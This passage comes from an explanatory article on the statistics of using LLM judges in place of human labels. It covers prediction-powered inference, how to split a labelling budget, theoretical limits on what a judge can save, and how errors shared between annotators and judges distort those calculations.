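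*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats the three-level estimator as a special case of a more general method. Its version multiplies the annotator and judge labels by weights, as PPI++ does. In the example, the best weights are about 0.79 and 0.61, and they would lower the typical error for the first chatbot from 2.4 points to 2.2. The general method also optimizes which raters label which items. Every rater first labels a pilot sample, which is used to estimate how the labels vary together. The method then solves for the best use of the remaining budget.

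The pilot can be rough. If the team assumed a 5% annotator error rate when the true rate was 10%, it would buy too few specialist labels, but the typical error in the final estimate would rise only from 2.4 points to 2.5. Reusing the pilot labels in that estimate saves money but introduces a small bias that vanishes as the samples grow.

A more expensive rater isn't necessarily more useful. When Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimated how often users preferred one chatbot to another, labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with human choices no better than labels from the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using Pro as the only judge was never the best option, although using both models worked well with a large budget.

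*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a simple way to check whether a budget already spent was divided well. The division is best when the reference labels' share of the variance equals their share of the cost. One of the paper's examples had 1,000 judge scores and 50 reference labels, and each label cost about 16 times as much as a score. The reference labels made up 44% of the cost but about 90% of the variance, so the study had too few of them. With the same budget, the most precise division would have been 17 reference labels per 100 judge scores instead of 5.

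They also suggest using about 50 to 200 reference labels to check whether a correction still holds for a new system. That is enough to notice a large failure, but with 200 specialist labels, a team would find its annotators' 4-point bias on the persuasive chatbot statistically significant only about 30% of the time.

### How much a judge can save

Even with perfect reference labels, a judge can replace only some of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that, for right-or-wrong labels, no unbiased correction can multiply the effective number of reference labels by more than

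1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the reference labels. The limit holds however many answers the judge labels, and it assumes that the team draws its reference sample purely at random. In the running example, ρ² is 0.36 against the truth, so 100 specialist labels could do the work of at most 157.

They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it grades. In that case, debiasing can at most halve the number of reference labels needed. This limit arises because a good chatbot makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Suppose the running example's judge grades 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. It rejects 75 of the 100 wrong answers but also 135 of the 900 correct ones, so most of its rejections are false alarms. ρ² falls to about 0.20, and the judge saves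 at most a fifth of the labels.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Dorner and colleagues found that strong judges increased the value of human labels by a factor of less than two, often much less, except when they graded a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but the factor still didn't exceed two when the judge was weaker than the system it graded. The gain could be larger if judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades could at most quadruple the value of the labels.

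The same limit applies when specialists correct ordinary annotators' labels. If the annotators are right 90% of the time and the chatbot 95%, using the annotators' labels can reduce the number of specialist labels needed by only about a quarter.

Whether even a modest gain is worth the effort depends on the correction and the task. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4. In simulations, the effective number of human labels grew by about half at that level. Lee and colleagues found that, with the Rogan-Gladen correction, none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena would beat the same number of human labels alone, though the stronger judges came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did beat human labels alone.

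A judge can also make an estimate less precise. Plain prediction-powered inference gives the judge's labels full weight, so a poor judge adds more noise than it removes, even in fairly large samples. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) used 500 human labels to estimate how hedging words affect the perceived politeness of online requests. Adding GPT-4o's labels reduced the estimate's precision to what about 416 human labels alone would give.

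PPI++ avoids this in large samples, but in small ones it has to set the judge's weight from very few human labels, and errors in the weight add noise. The threshold of 1/√(n − 2) described earlier applies if the team uses all its labels both to set the weight and to make the estimate, but this makes the intervals too narrow. In a test by Mani and colleagues on protein data, intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the reference labels alone, even though the correlation was 0.81. Setting the weight on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half fixes this, but raises the threshold for normally distributed scores to 1/√(n/2 − 2). With a correlation of 0.2, the team then needs more than 54 labels before the judge helps, instead of more than 27.

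Choosing which items people label can make a budget go further. Gligorić and colleagues sent people more of the texts on which GPT-4o had reported low confidence, then weighted the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. All five of their estimates improved, by the equivalent of 30% to 319% more human labels. The method depends on the judge being less confident where it errs. If a fluent style makes a judge both wrong and confident, people will see few of those mistakes, and each one they do see will carry a large weight and make the estimate less stable.

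### How dependent labels mislead the budget

All these rules use the correlation or disagreement between the judge and the reference labels. Shared errors distort both, so a team can misjudge how many human labels it needs. In the running example, the judge's true error rates are the same in every column of this table.

| | Annotators with independent errors | Annotators with shared errors | The truth |
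|---|---|---|---|
| ρ² between judge and reference | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Largest gain in effective labels | 1.30 times | 1.68 times | 1.57 times |

When annotators share the judge's errors, the judge looks more useful than it is and barely passes the 0.4 rule. Two teams with the same judge and equally accurate annotators would therefore reach opposite decisions about using it if only one team's annotators shared the judge's errors. Choi and colleagues similarly note that mistakes in human labels can shift the threshold at which a judge appears worth using.

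The team with shared errors would also collect too few human labels. Suppose it wants the calibration sample to contribute a margin of error of 3 points under prediction-powered inference. It would need about 1,070 annotator labels if the errors were independent, but with shared errors the formula gives only about 750. The team would collect 30% fewer labels and report the same margin, but its estimate would still centre on 58% instead of 60%. If annotators copied every verdict, they would never disagree with the judge, and the formula would give a sample size close to zero.

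Studies that use one AI model as the reference for another face the same risk. To calculate the best way to divide a budget, Landesberg and Narayan use GPT-5's scores as the reference and GPT-4.1 nano's as the judge's. Both models come from OpenAI and received identical instructions. If both models overrate the same answers, the calculation understates how many independent labels the study needs. Landesberg and Narayan state separately that they assume the reference matches the ideal judgement, and they leave it to experts in the subject to determine whether it does.

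In their second experiment, GPT-4o-mini predicted whether pieces of code would pass their unit tests, and the researchers corrected its predictions using test results for code by GPT-4o. When they applied this correction to GPT-4o-mini's own code, the corrected estimate overstated the pass rate by 6.5 points. They attribute this to the model judging its own work. The unit tests revealed the error, which a reference from the same model might have hidden.

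The three-level design protects the budget in a similar way, because it measures both the annotators and the judge against specialists. This protection weakens if the specialists are misled by the same cues. If they missed half of the 57 mistakes that the judge and annotators share, the annotators' measured error rate would drop from 10% to about 7%. The team would then spend less of its budget on specialist labels, even though the specialists' mistakes had caused the apparent improvement.
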